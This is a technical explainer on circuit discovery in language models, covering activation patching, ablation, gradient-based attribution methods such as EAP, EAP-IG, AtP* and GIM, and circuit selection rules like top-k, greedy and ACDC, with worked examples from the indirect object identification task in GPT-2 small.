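# Single-Patch Effect Scores and Combined Interventions in Language Model Circuit Discovery

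## What is a circuit, and what does patching one component do?

A circuit is the set of internal parts of a language model that together carry out a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Circuit discovery is the search for these parts, and it belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers usually look for a circuit by changing one part of the model, rerunning it, and measuring how much the output changes. They repeat this for every other part and include the parts with the largest effects in the circuit.

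Much of what the field knows about this procedure comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards. It is useful because Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, analysed one of its behaviours largely by hand and named 26 components that carry it out. Researchers still test new methods against that list. *Beyond Patching* (2026), for instance, ranks all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and counts how many of the 26 rank near the top.

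### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits.

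This is one reason circuit studies so often measure the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. If the logit for "Mary" is 3.56 higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this measure to probability. A component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the logit's starting value. They also warn that a change that damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

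A language model carries information from the tokens to the logits in the residual stream, which is a long vector of numbers for each token position. Each vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it gives a weight to every position up to that point and brings over a transformed mix of what the stream holds there. A head "attends" to the positions with large weights. It sets the weights by comparing a query vector, computed at the position it writes to, with a key vector at each position it could read from. An MLP layer works on each position separately.

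Heads and MLP layers never overwrite the stream. They add to it. Writing $x_{\ell-1}$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell^i$ for head $i$ of that layer:

$$z_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{12} h_\ell^i(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = z_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z_\ell)$$

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. The stream at that point is the sum of the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Each head and MLP layer computes a non-linear function of the stream it reads, so changing an early head's output also changes the later terms in the sum.

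The running sum also lets information bypass any single component. If we change what one head writes, the other contributions still reach later layers as before. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) builds on this point.

### What counts as a circuit

One can draw the whole model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from one node to another when the second reads something that the first wrote to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define it more practically as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. Studies differ in whether they select whole heads or single connections between components.

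Under the practical wording, several different subgraphs can pass, although the phrase "the circuit" tends to suggest there is only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five sizes of the openly available Pythia models, on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found with rare tokens also worked with common ones and vice versa, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the computations differed.

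### The example task

Wang and colleagues studied a behaviour called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, "John", appears twice. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, with the two names in either order and random single-token names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also gives some probability to words that are not names.

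An experiment on this behaviour needs a second prompt that lacks the useful information. The usual choice keeps the template but fills it with three unrelated names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the recipe can't identify an answer. The original is called the clean prompt, and the altered one is called the corrupted prompt.

Other corruptions reveal different components. If a researcher swaps the roles of the two names, so that "John" becomes the right answer, the corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name, and components that deal with the repetition become much harder to see. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that all four of the circuit's "induction heads", which help to detect the repetition, rank outside the top 26 heads under this swap. When the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names instead, one of the four ranks second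 among all the heads.

### One patch, step by step

The head L9H9, for example, is head 9 in layer 9. Counting starts at zero, so it is the tenth head of the tenth layer. Wang and colleagues write it as 9.9. To find out how much the model depends on it for IOI, a researcher does the following.

1. Run the clean prompt and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save the output of L9H9.
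3. Run the clean prompt again. When the computation gets to L9H9, discard its output and insert the saved one. Everything before this point is the same as in step 1, and everything after it recomputes from the altered stream.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the one from step 1.

This procedure, which puts corrupted information into a clean run, is called noising. In denoising, the researcher saves the head's output from the clean run, inserts it into a run on the corrupted prompt, and checks how much of the preference for "Mary" returns. The researcher measures the same two names in both directions, even though neither occurs in the corrupted prompt.

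With $Y$ for the logit difference and $M$ for the component, the two effects are:

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean, with } M \text{ from corrupted})$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(\text{corrupted, with } M \text{ from clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted})$$

The order of subtraction differs between noising and denoising so that the sign means the same thing in both. A positive effect means the component helps the model towards the right answer, and a negative effect means it gets in the way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects over 1,000 prompt pairs. Head L9H9 has a noising effect of +0.294 and a denoising effect of +2.575. Another head, L10H7, has a noising effect of −1.25, so the model does better at the task when this head gets its corrupted output.

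The two results differ nearly ninefold, even though the head, prompts and measure are the same. Noising tests whether the behaviour in the clean run depends on the head's normal output. Denoising tests whether that output is enough to restore the behaviour in a run that starts out corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that one does not imply the other, and that components wired together like an AND gate or an OR gate can be detected in one direction but missed in the other. A late head's saved output also reflects clean versions of every earlier component, so denoising that head can restore the effects of several heads at once.

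In an ordinary patch, all later components react to the change, and the score includes their reactions. To separate a head's own contribution from these reactions, Wang and colleagues used a narrower technique, path patching, for most of their discoveries. It freezes all the other heads at their clean values while computing what the patched head would send to one chosen target, such as the final logits or another head's query. Only that target receives the altered input. The narrower technique seems to have mattered, because ordinary single-head patching on IOI, measured by logit difference, flagged only one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output (Zhang and Nanda, 2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*).

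### Ablation

Patching copies specific information from one prompt into another. Ablation aims only to remove a component's information, and researchers must choose what to put in its place.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Zeros aren't neutral, because later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and zero can be far from that average. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with the component's average over a set of prompts. The average keeps information that is constant across the set, such as the fact that the head is writing a name, and loses information that varies, such as which name. The choice of set therefore matters. One name occurs twice in every ordinary IOI prompt, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved that fact. Wang and colleagues averaged over the prompts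 with three unrelated names, separately for each template to keep the grammatical information at each position intact.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. If that prompt is the matched corrupted prompt, resample ablation is the same operation as noising. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend it over the alternatives because the researcher controls what changes. In their example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Setting an activation to zero could remove the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that it is about a location, while patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

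Some earlier work added random noise to the encodings of the key tokens instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping the tokens and found that the two methods produced different sets of important heads on IOI. With noise, L0H10 appeared to harm performance on some measures, although Wang and colleagues had good evidence that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise puts the model into states that normal text never produces, but they call their evidence for this tentative.

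Researchers judge a finished circuit by ablating everything outside it. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit discovery, the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

### The heads behind the IOI task

Wang and colleagues sorted their 26 heads into seven groups. The roles below refer to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

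| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | At the word after the first "John", they record that the preceding word was "John". |
| Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", they attend to the first one and note its position. |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | They also detect the repetition at the second "John", by finding the record that the previous token heads left. |
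| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At the final word, they pick up this information and turn the name movers' attention away from "John". |
| Name mover heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the final word, they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. |
| Backup name mover heads | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | They do little of the copying normally, and more of it when a researcher removes the name movers. |
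| Negative name mover heads | L10H7, L11H10 | They attend to names as the name movers do, but push the logit of the name down. |

The evidence for these labels is uneven. It is good for the name movers, which put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. In a separate test of copying, all three scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To test the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues patched all four at once from prompts that altered only some of the information about "John". When the prompts reversed the information about his position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. When they kept his position but replaced his name with a random one, it fell only to 2.45. These heads seem to signal which position to avoid more than which name to avoid.

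The backup group is more loosely defined. It consists of the eight heads outside the other groups whose direct effect passed a 2% threshold after the name movers were removed, a choice Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. The negative heads may exist to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong, but this is a guess.

### Scored one at a time, used in groups

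Scoring every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts. Testing every possible set of heads would take 2<sup>144</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>. So researchers score heads one at a time while exploring, and patch many together only after they have chosen a circuit, to confirm it. Choosing a circuit from single-head scores can mislead them, because it assumes that a head's score indicates the effect it will have when other heads are patched too.

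Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their circuit. Knocking out any one of them other than the first left GPT-2 small still good at the task, but knocking out all eleven after the first brought the mean logit difference down to −1.1, so that the model on average preferred the wrong name. A ranking by single effects would have put most of these layers near the bottom. Attention heads, especially the name movers, show similar mismatches between single and combined effects. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general problem, because individual effects need not add up to the effect of a circuit. Researchers score heads one at a time but then keep or remove them in groups, which raises the question of whether the scores predict the group's effect.

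## How is a component's single-patch score computed?

A component's score can mislead a researcher about a group of components in two ways. The score may be inaccurate even for that component, usually because the researcher estimated the effect instead of running the patch (estimation error). Or the score may be accurate for the component alone, but the group's joint effect includes an interaction that no single score captures. Better estimates reduce estimation error but still don't capture interactions.

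### The average change in probability

One common score is the change in the probability of the correct token when a researcher patches one component, averaged over prompts. For a component $M$ and $N$ prompt pairs with correct tokens $r_i$, in the denoising direction:

$$S(M)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[P(r_i \mid \text{corrupted}_i\text{, with } M \text{ from clean}_i)-P(r_i\mid\text{corrupted}_i)\Big]$$

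In a made-up example with three prompt pairs, restoring a head raises the probability of the right name from 0.03 to 0.12 on the first pair and from 0.05 to 0.08 on the second, but lowers it from 0.04 to 0.01 on the third. The changes are +0.09, +0.03 and −0.03, so the head's score is +0.03.

Meng and colleagues used this kind of score in 2022 to study how GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, adds random noise to the encodings of the subject's tokens in a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", restores some clean activations, and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. The largest effects came from restoring early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and they proposed that the model retrieves the fact there.

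Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 prompt pairs, but swapped the subject for another one ("The Colosseum") instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 mostly disappeared. Across their variations, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects. They don't conclude that noise exaggerates, since swapping gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J. (Both versions restored several neighbouring layers at once, which complicates the comparison with single-layer scores.)

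In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, adding noise to the second "John" made the name movers split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, instead of attending mainly to the right one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it when the corruption was a swapped name. A head can therefore get a low denoising score under noise because the noise has also damaged the heads that use its output.

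The choice of which token to corrupt also matters. The patches that missed most of the name movers changed only the second "John". When Zhang and Nanda changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every combination of corruption and output measure flagged all three name movers. The results differ because the patches traced different information, not because of estimation error, since every score came from a real patch.

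### Probability, log-probability or logit difference

Probability can't fall below zero, so using it to measure a patch's effect can hide components that hurt the answer. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they swapped the second "John" for "Mary", the probability of the original right answer averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The cutoff for a harmful head was −0.027. L11H10, one of the two negative name movers, scored −0.022, so it was missed. When they used logit difference instead, they detected both negative heads.

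The problem gets worse with a stronger corruption. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer dropped to about 0.0005. They could then no longer detect either negative head using probability, but still detected both using logit difference. Because probability is bounded between 0 and 1, effects on it also may not add up even when the effects on the logits do.

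Log-probability has no floor. On a single prompt, a fall from 0.03 to 0.008 is a change of only 0.022 in probability but of 1.3 in log-probability. Writing $\ell_r$ for the logit of token $r$:

$$\log P(r)=\ell_r-\log\sum_{t}e^{\ell_t}$$

The last term includes every token in the vocabulary, so log-probability can rise for reasons unrelated to the right answer. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the example of a corrupted prompt on which the model assigns "Rome" a very high probability. A patch that only lowers the logit for "Rome" raises the log-probability of every other city, including "Paris". Nanda suggests comparing "Paris" with a third city, such as "Berlin", to test whether the patch brought in information specific to Paris.

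In a logit difference the last term cancels, because it is the same for both tokens. A head that raises all names equally cancels too, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda recommend this measure. They rescale it so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run:

$$\frac{\text{LD}(\text{patched})-\text{LD}(\text{corrupted})}{\text{LD}(\text{clean})-\text{LD}(\text{corrupted})}$$

The rescaled number can mislead when the corrupted prompt reverses the answer. Nanda notes that the logit difference then runs from $-x$ to $x$, so setting all the logits to zero "recovers" 50% without adding any information. The logit difference also depends on which wrong answer is chosen. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used log-probability instead, partly because this second token may mean little when several continuations are plausible. They give IOI as an example.

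For IOI with the usual two names, the logit difference still seems the better choice, because the question is which of the two names gets the higher logit.

### Signed and absolute rankings

Researchers can rank components by signed score, which puts the most helpful first, or by absolute score, which puts the most influential first. The negative head L10H7, with a noising effect of −1.25, ranks far above the name mover L9H9 by absolute score but near the bottom by signed score.

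Whether to rank components by absolute effect or by positive effect alone depends on what the circuit is for. A researcher who wants the smallest set of components that does the task well would leave L10H7 out, but one who wants to reproduce the model's behaviour, including the effects that lower the correct answer's logit, needs it. Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the absolute value of its average effect. Nanda mentions both options and gives the negative name movers as the reason to consider only positive scores.

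The score also depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values before or after averaging. In the example with three prompt pairs, the average effect is 0.03, but the average of the absolute effects is 0.05, because averaging first lets opposite effects cancel. Either way, a component that matters on only a few prompts gets a small score. Kramár and colleagues saw this with some components that responded only to one name in IOI.

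### From patches to gradients

Computing an exact score takes one forward pass, or run of the model, per component per prompt pair. For 144 heads and 1,000 pairs, that is 144,000 runs, which is manageable for GPT-2 small. But a researcher may want to patch single neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer, at each token position. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

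Attribution patching, which Nanda developed, estimates all of the effects at once. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the clean prompt, $a'$ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and $\delta=a'-a$. With the prompt fixed, the output measure $Y$ is a function of this activation, and a Taylor expansion around the clean value gives:

$$Y(a+\delta)=Y(a)+\nabla Y(a)\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta+\dots$$

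The gradient $\nabla Y(a)$ contains the slope of the output with respect to each number in the activation. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only the slope term:

$$\text{noising effect}=Y(a)-Y(a')\approx(a-a')\cdot\nabla Y(a)$$

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, computes the slope for every activation in one backward pass through the model. Two forward passes and one backward pass can therefore score every component on a prompt pair. Nanda estimates that scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL is about 30,000 times faster this way than patching each one separately. To estimate denoising effects, researchers take the gradient on the corrupted prompt instead.

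On IOI in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for head outputs and most layer outputs, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. A straight-line approximation works best for small changes, and replacing the whole stream is a large change.

The estimate for an attention layer is exactly the sum of the estimates for its heads, because the formula is linear. The real effects need not add up this way, since the heads may interact when patched together. Across layers, the estimates don't add up either, because an early head's gradient already includes its effect through later heads. Nanda recommends the method for generating hypotheses but considers it badly suited to studying how several patched components work together.

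### Scoring connections

The same approach works for edges. Syed and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of changing what one component $u$ sends to one later component $v$. As Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write it, with $h_v$ for the input to $v$:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(a_u-a_u')\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial h_v}$$

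The input to $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so the gradient at that input is the same for every edge into $v$. One backward pass is therefore enough for all the edges, whereas exact edge patching needs a forward pass for each edge, and a large model can have billions of edges.

### When the gradient is nearly flat

Estimating a patch's effect from a slope can give a value that is far too small for attention heads. A head turns its attention scores into weights with a softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and on the clean prompt the score for "Mary" is 6 higher than the score for the other position. "Mary" then gets a weight of 0.998. If the corrupted prompt makes the scores equal, the weight falls by 0.498, to 0.5. But the softmax curve is almost flat at the clean value, with a slope of about 0.0025. Multiplying that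 slope by the score change of 6 gives an estimated fall of 0.015, about thirty times too small.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) address this problem with EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains the reason for it: where the gradient is close to zero, EAP gives a small score however much the activation matters. EAP-IG averages the gradient at $m$ points on the straight line between the encodings of the corrupted prompt $x'$ and the clean prompt $x$:

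$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(a_u-a_u')\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial h_v}\bigg|_{x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')}$$

In the attention example, averaging the slopes at score gaps of 1, 3 and 5 gives an estimate of 0.497, which is almost exactly right. But EAP-IG moves the whole input along the line, as *Beyond Patching* describes, so all the components change together while the researcher collects the gradients. An exact single patch changes one component and leaves the rest of the clean input in place, so EAP-IG isn't simply a more precise estimate of the single effect.

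AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' improved version of attribution patching, scores a query or key by recomputing the softmax with the patched value, which gives the true change in the attention weights. It uses the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, it corrected most of the cases where plain attribution patching had ranked an important component too low.

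### When two effects nearly cancel

AtP\* also targets another source of false negatives, which are important components with low estimated scores. A component can help the answer directly but hurt it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

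To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and recompute all the scores each time. They then average the absolute values over the layers, with a small rescaling. This method, GradDrop, takes one backward pass per layer, so twelve in GPT-2 small. It recovered some neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. The benefit shrinks with many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another. For attention components scored over many prompts, they recommend the softmax correction without GradDrop.

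Kramár and colleagues worry more about false negatives than false positives because false positives are easy to catch. A researcher can run exact patches on the top-ranked components and discard any that don't matter. Finding a component that the estimate missed would require patching all the others too. As a partial check, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and compute an upper limit on the effect that any one of them could have. This check assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions could undermine it.

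AtP\* approximates the exact single-patch effect, so it has the same limitations. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that a component's true single-patch effect can be small if later components compensate for the patch, and their evaluation wouldn't count the resulting low score as an error.

### How large is the estimation error?

Attribution patching's error can be large even for the most important components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared it with exact patching on 14 model-task combinations, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged across the combinations from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, and was 18% for IOI in GPT-2 small.

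Attribution patching underestimates the effect of head L4H11, one of the previous token heads, by a factor of 4.4. As a result, the head ranks 27th by attribution patching but 7th by exact patching. A researcher who kept only the top 26 heads by attribution patching would leave it out.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. For the MLP neurons they examined, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which they can compute for one component without building the whole Hessian. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this cut the error from 18% to 12%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3%.

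The correction can also increase the error. On IOI in Pythia-410M, where the patches are unusually large, one step raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps lowered it only to 18%.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to run a few exact patches and use them to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They measure a small sample exactly, shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and use the remaining computing time to run exact patches for the largest estimates. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the largest estimates. That simpler method already found almost all of the ten largest effects, so the correction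 mostly makes the size of the scores more accurate.

Corrections learned from other prompts were less dependable. They cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task, but raised it by 52% on IOI in one of the two models.

### What a perfect single score leaves out

The Taylor expansion also shows where interactions enter. Suppose a researcher shifts several components at once, each by its own $\delta_i$. Up to second order, the change in the output is:

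$$\sum_i \nabla_i Y\cdot\delta_i+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i+\sum_{i<j}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first sum. Zhang and Wang's correction adds the second, which also treats each component separately. The third sum contains the interactions between pairs, which even an exact single patch can't measure. With 144 heads there are 10,296 pairs, not counting groups of three or more. Zhang and Wang leave out the interaction terms because these don't affect the ranking of single effects, though they do affect a circuit as a whole. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that accurate single effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

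### Gradients that aim at joint effects

Edin and colleagues change the target. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), alters backpropagation so that a component's score reflects what happens when related components change too. Their main example is a head that gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each, where both positions hold the same information. If a researcher removes either attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the other position and the output stays the same. Removing both changes the output. With $s_j$ for the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ for the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the slope for the attention score is:

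$$s_j\sum_k s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

When the important positions carry the same information, the differences $g_j-g_k$ between them are zero and the slope is nearly zero. The small slope is accurate in this case, because changing one score has almost no effect.

GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It flattens the attention weights, so that positions with different information count for more and the slope doesn't vanish.
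- It treats the rescaling of the residual stream as fixed. Normally, removing one component's output makes the model scale up the others, which hides part of the loss.
- It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If $Q=4X$, $K=5X$ and $X=3$, the product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero removes 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts a loss of 360.

The halving corrects an estimate that was too large for a single change. The other two modifications are designed to move the score away from the single effect. Consistent with this, Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated single effects worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching.

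Yet GIM often selects better circuits. Edin and colleagues tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tasks for comparing such methods. The scores below reflect how much of the model's performance the selected circuits keep across a range of circuit sizes. Higher scores are better, and a score can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components that hurt performance can outperform the full model.

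| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

Exact edge patching scores narrowly best on GPT-2 small but clearly below both EAP-IG and GIM on Qwen, which suggests that estimation error is not the only problem. Three columns are not much evidence, though, and part of GIM's lead may come from distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones, since it does about as well as EAP-IG on a second measure that ranks edges by absolute score. GIM also assumes that a change always affects all the interacting attention scores together, which Edin and colleagues themselves call naive.

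## How does a ranking become a set of components, and how is the set tested?

To turn a ranked list into a circuit, a researcher has to decide where to cut the list and whether to keep the original scores or remeasure the remaining components each time the set changes. If components interact, the original and remeasured scores can lead to quite different circuits.

### Three selection rules

Let $v(S)$ be the amount of the behaviour that returns when a researcher gives the components in a set $S$ their clean activations and leaves all the others corrupted. The simplest rule, top-k, measures each component once:

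1. Measure $v(\{M\})$ for every component $M$.
2. Sort the components by this value.
3. Keep the first $k$, or all those above a chosen threshold.

Greedy selection builds the set one component at a time:

1. Start with an empty set $S$.
2. For every component $M$ outside $S$, measure the marginal effect $v(S\cup\{M\})-v(S)$.
3. Add the component with the largest marginal effect.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $S$ has $k$ components or no addition helps.

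ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the whole model and removes edges:

1. Visit the components in order, from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into the current component, replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt. Leave all earlier removals in place.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities are from those of the full model. If removing this edge increased the distance by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove it permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

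On a task where GPT-2 small has to give a year later than the one in the prompt, ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

A made-up example with three heads shows how the rules differ. Heads A and B carry the same information, and C carries something else.

| Heads with clean activations | Behaviour restored |
|---|---|
| A | 3.0 |
| B | 2.9 |
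| C | 2.0 |
| A and B | 3.0 |
| A and C | 5.0 |
| B and C | 4.9 |
| A, B and C | 5.0 |

Top-k with $k=2$ selects A and B, which together restore no more than A alone. Greedy selection also takes A first, but then remeasures the remaining components. B would add nothing to A and C would add 2.0, so it selects A and C.

Suppose a researcher instead prunes these heads the way ACDC prunes edges, removing any head whose removal worsens the metric by less than 0.5. If the researcher tests A first, removing it worsens the metric by only 0.1, so A is removed, and B and C have to stay. If the researcher tests B first, B is removed, and A and C stay. Both circuits work well, but whether A is included depends on the testing order. ACDC's fixed direction, from output to input, doesn't fully determine that order, because a component can have many incoming edges and the researcher has to test them in some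 sequence.

Top-k selection doesn't depend on the order in which components are measured, because it measures each one only once. Greedy selection measures all the remaining components again after each addition, but it can't undo an early choice. ACDC tests each edge once, against what is left of the model at that point.

Greedy selection fails on a different pattern. If heads D and E restore nothing separately but 6.0 together, greedy selection and top-k would both leave them until last, because neither has a marginal effect until the other is in the set. Pruning would keep them, because removing either one would lose the full 6.0. However, small losses can accumulate during pruning. ACDC compares each removal with the current graph, so a hundred removals that each worsen the metric by slightly less than $\tau$ can together worsen it by almost $100\tau$.

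The rules also differ in how many measurements they require. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, top-k takes 144 measurements, and greedy selection of ten heads takes 1,395. ACDC takes up to one measurement per edge, or about 32,000.

### Ten heads with the effect of 144

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used both top-k and greedy selection to study gender bias in GPT-2. They measured bias on a prompt $u$ as a ratio of probabilities:

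$$y(u)=\frac{P(\text{anti-stereotypical continuation}\mid u)}{P(\text{stereotypical continuation}\mid u)}$$

After "The nurse said that", the model assigns "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. Vig and colleagues express effects as proportional changes, so the total effect of this replacement is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To score a component, they keep the original prompt, replace the component's activation with its activation from the altered prompt, and compute the proportional change in the ratio.

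The attention-head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". The altered prompt replaced "she" with "he". The experiments patched each head's attention weights, not its output.

In GPT-2 small, ten heads were enough to match the effect of patching all 144. The first six heads the greedy rule selected were all in layers 4 and 5. In three other sizes of GPT-2, 6% to 8% of the heads were enough on the same dataset.

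The other 134 heads may still have an influence. Vig and colleagues found that many heads reduce the effect, so the joint effect of all 144 includes contributions that cancel. A small group of heads that increase the effect can match that total without accounting for the rest. The total was also modest. Swapping the pronoun raised the ratio by an average of 25% on the prompts that remained after the researchers dropped those with negative or weak effects, and by 11.5% over all 160 prompts.

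The appendix by Vig and colleagues gives two conditions that together guarantee greedy selection at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best effect possible for a set of the same size: adding a component never lowers the joint effect, and a component's marginal effect never grows as the set grows. The gender bias measure satisfies neither condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Greedy selection was too slow for neurons, so they used top-k in batches of 96.

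Vig and colleagues also describe gender bias as "synergistic", meaning that some components amplify each other's effects. Their evidence comes mainly from neurons, which they tested with the "nurse" and "man" type of prompt. In GPT-2 small, the single effects of the neurons sum to 4.0, while their joint effect is 112.3. The results for attention heads give little support for synergy. Across the sizes of GPT-2, the sum of the heads' single effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, and Vig and colleagues conclude that the heads work mostly independently.

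Part of that gap comes from the scale used to measure effects. If two neurons each double the ratio and don't interact, each has an effect of 1, but together they multiply the ratio by four, for a joint effect of 3. Their effects add only when measured on the logarithm of the ratio, which is the logit difference when both answers are single tokens. On any one prompt, if the individual effects sum to 4.0, multiplication alone can produce a joint effect of at most $e^4-1$, or about 54.

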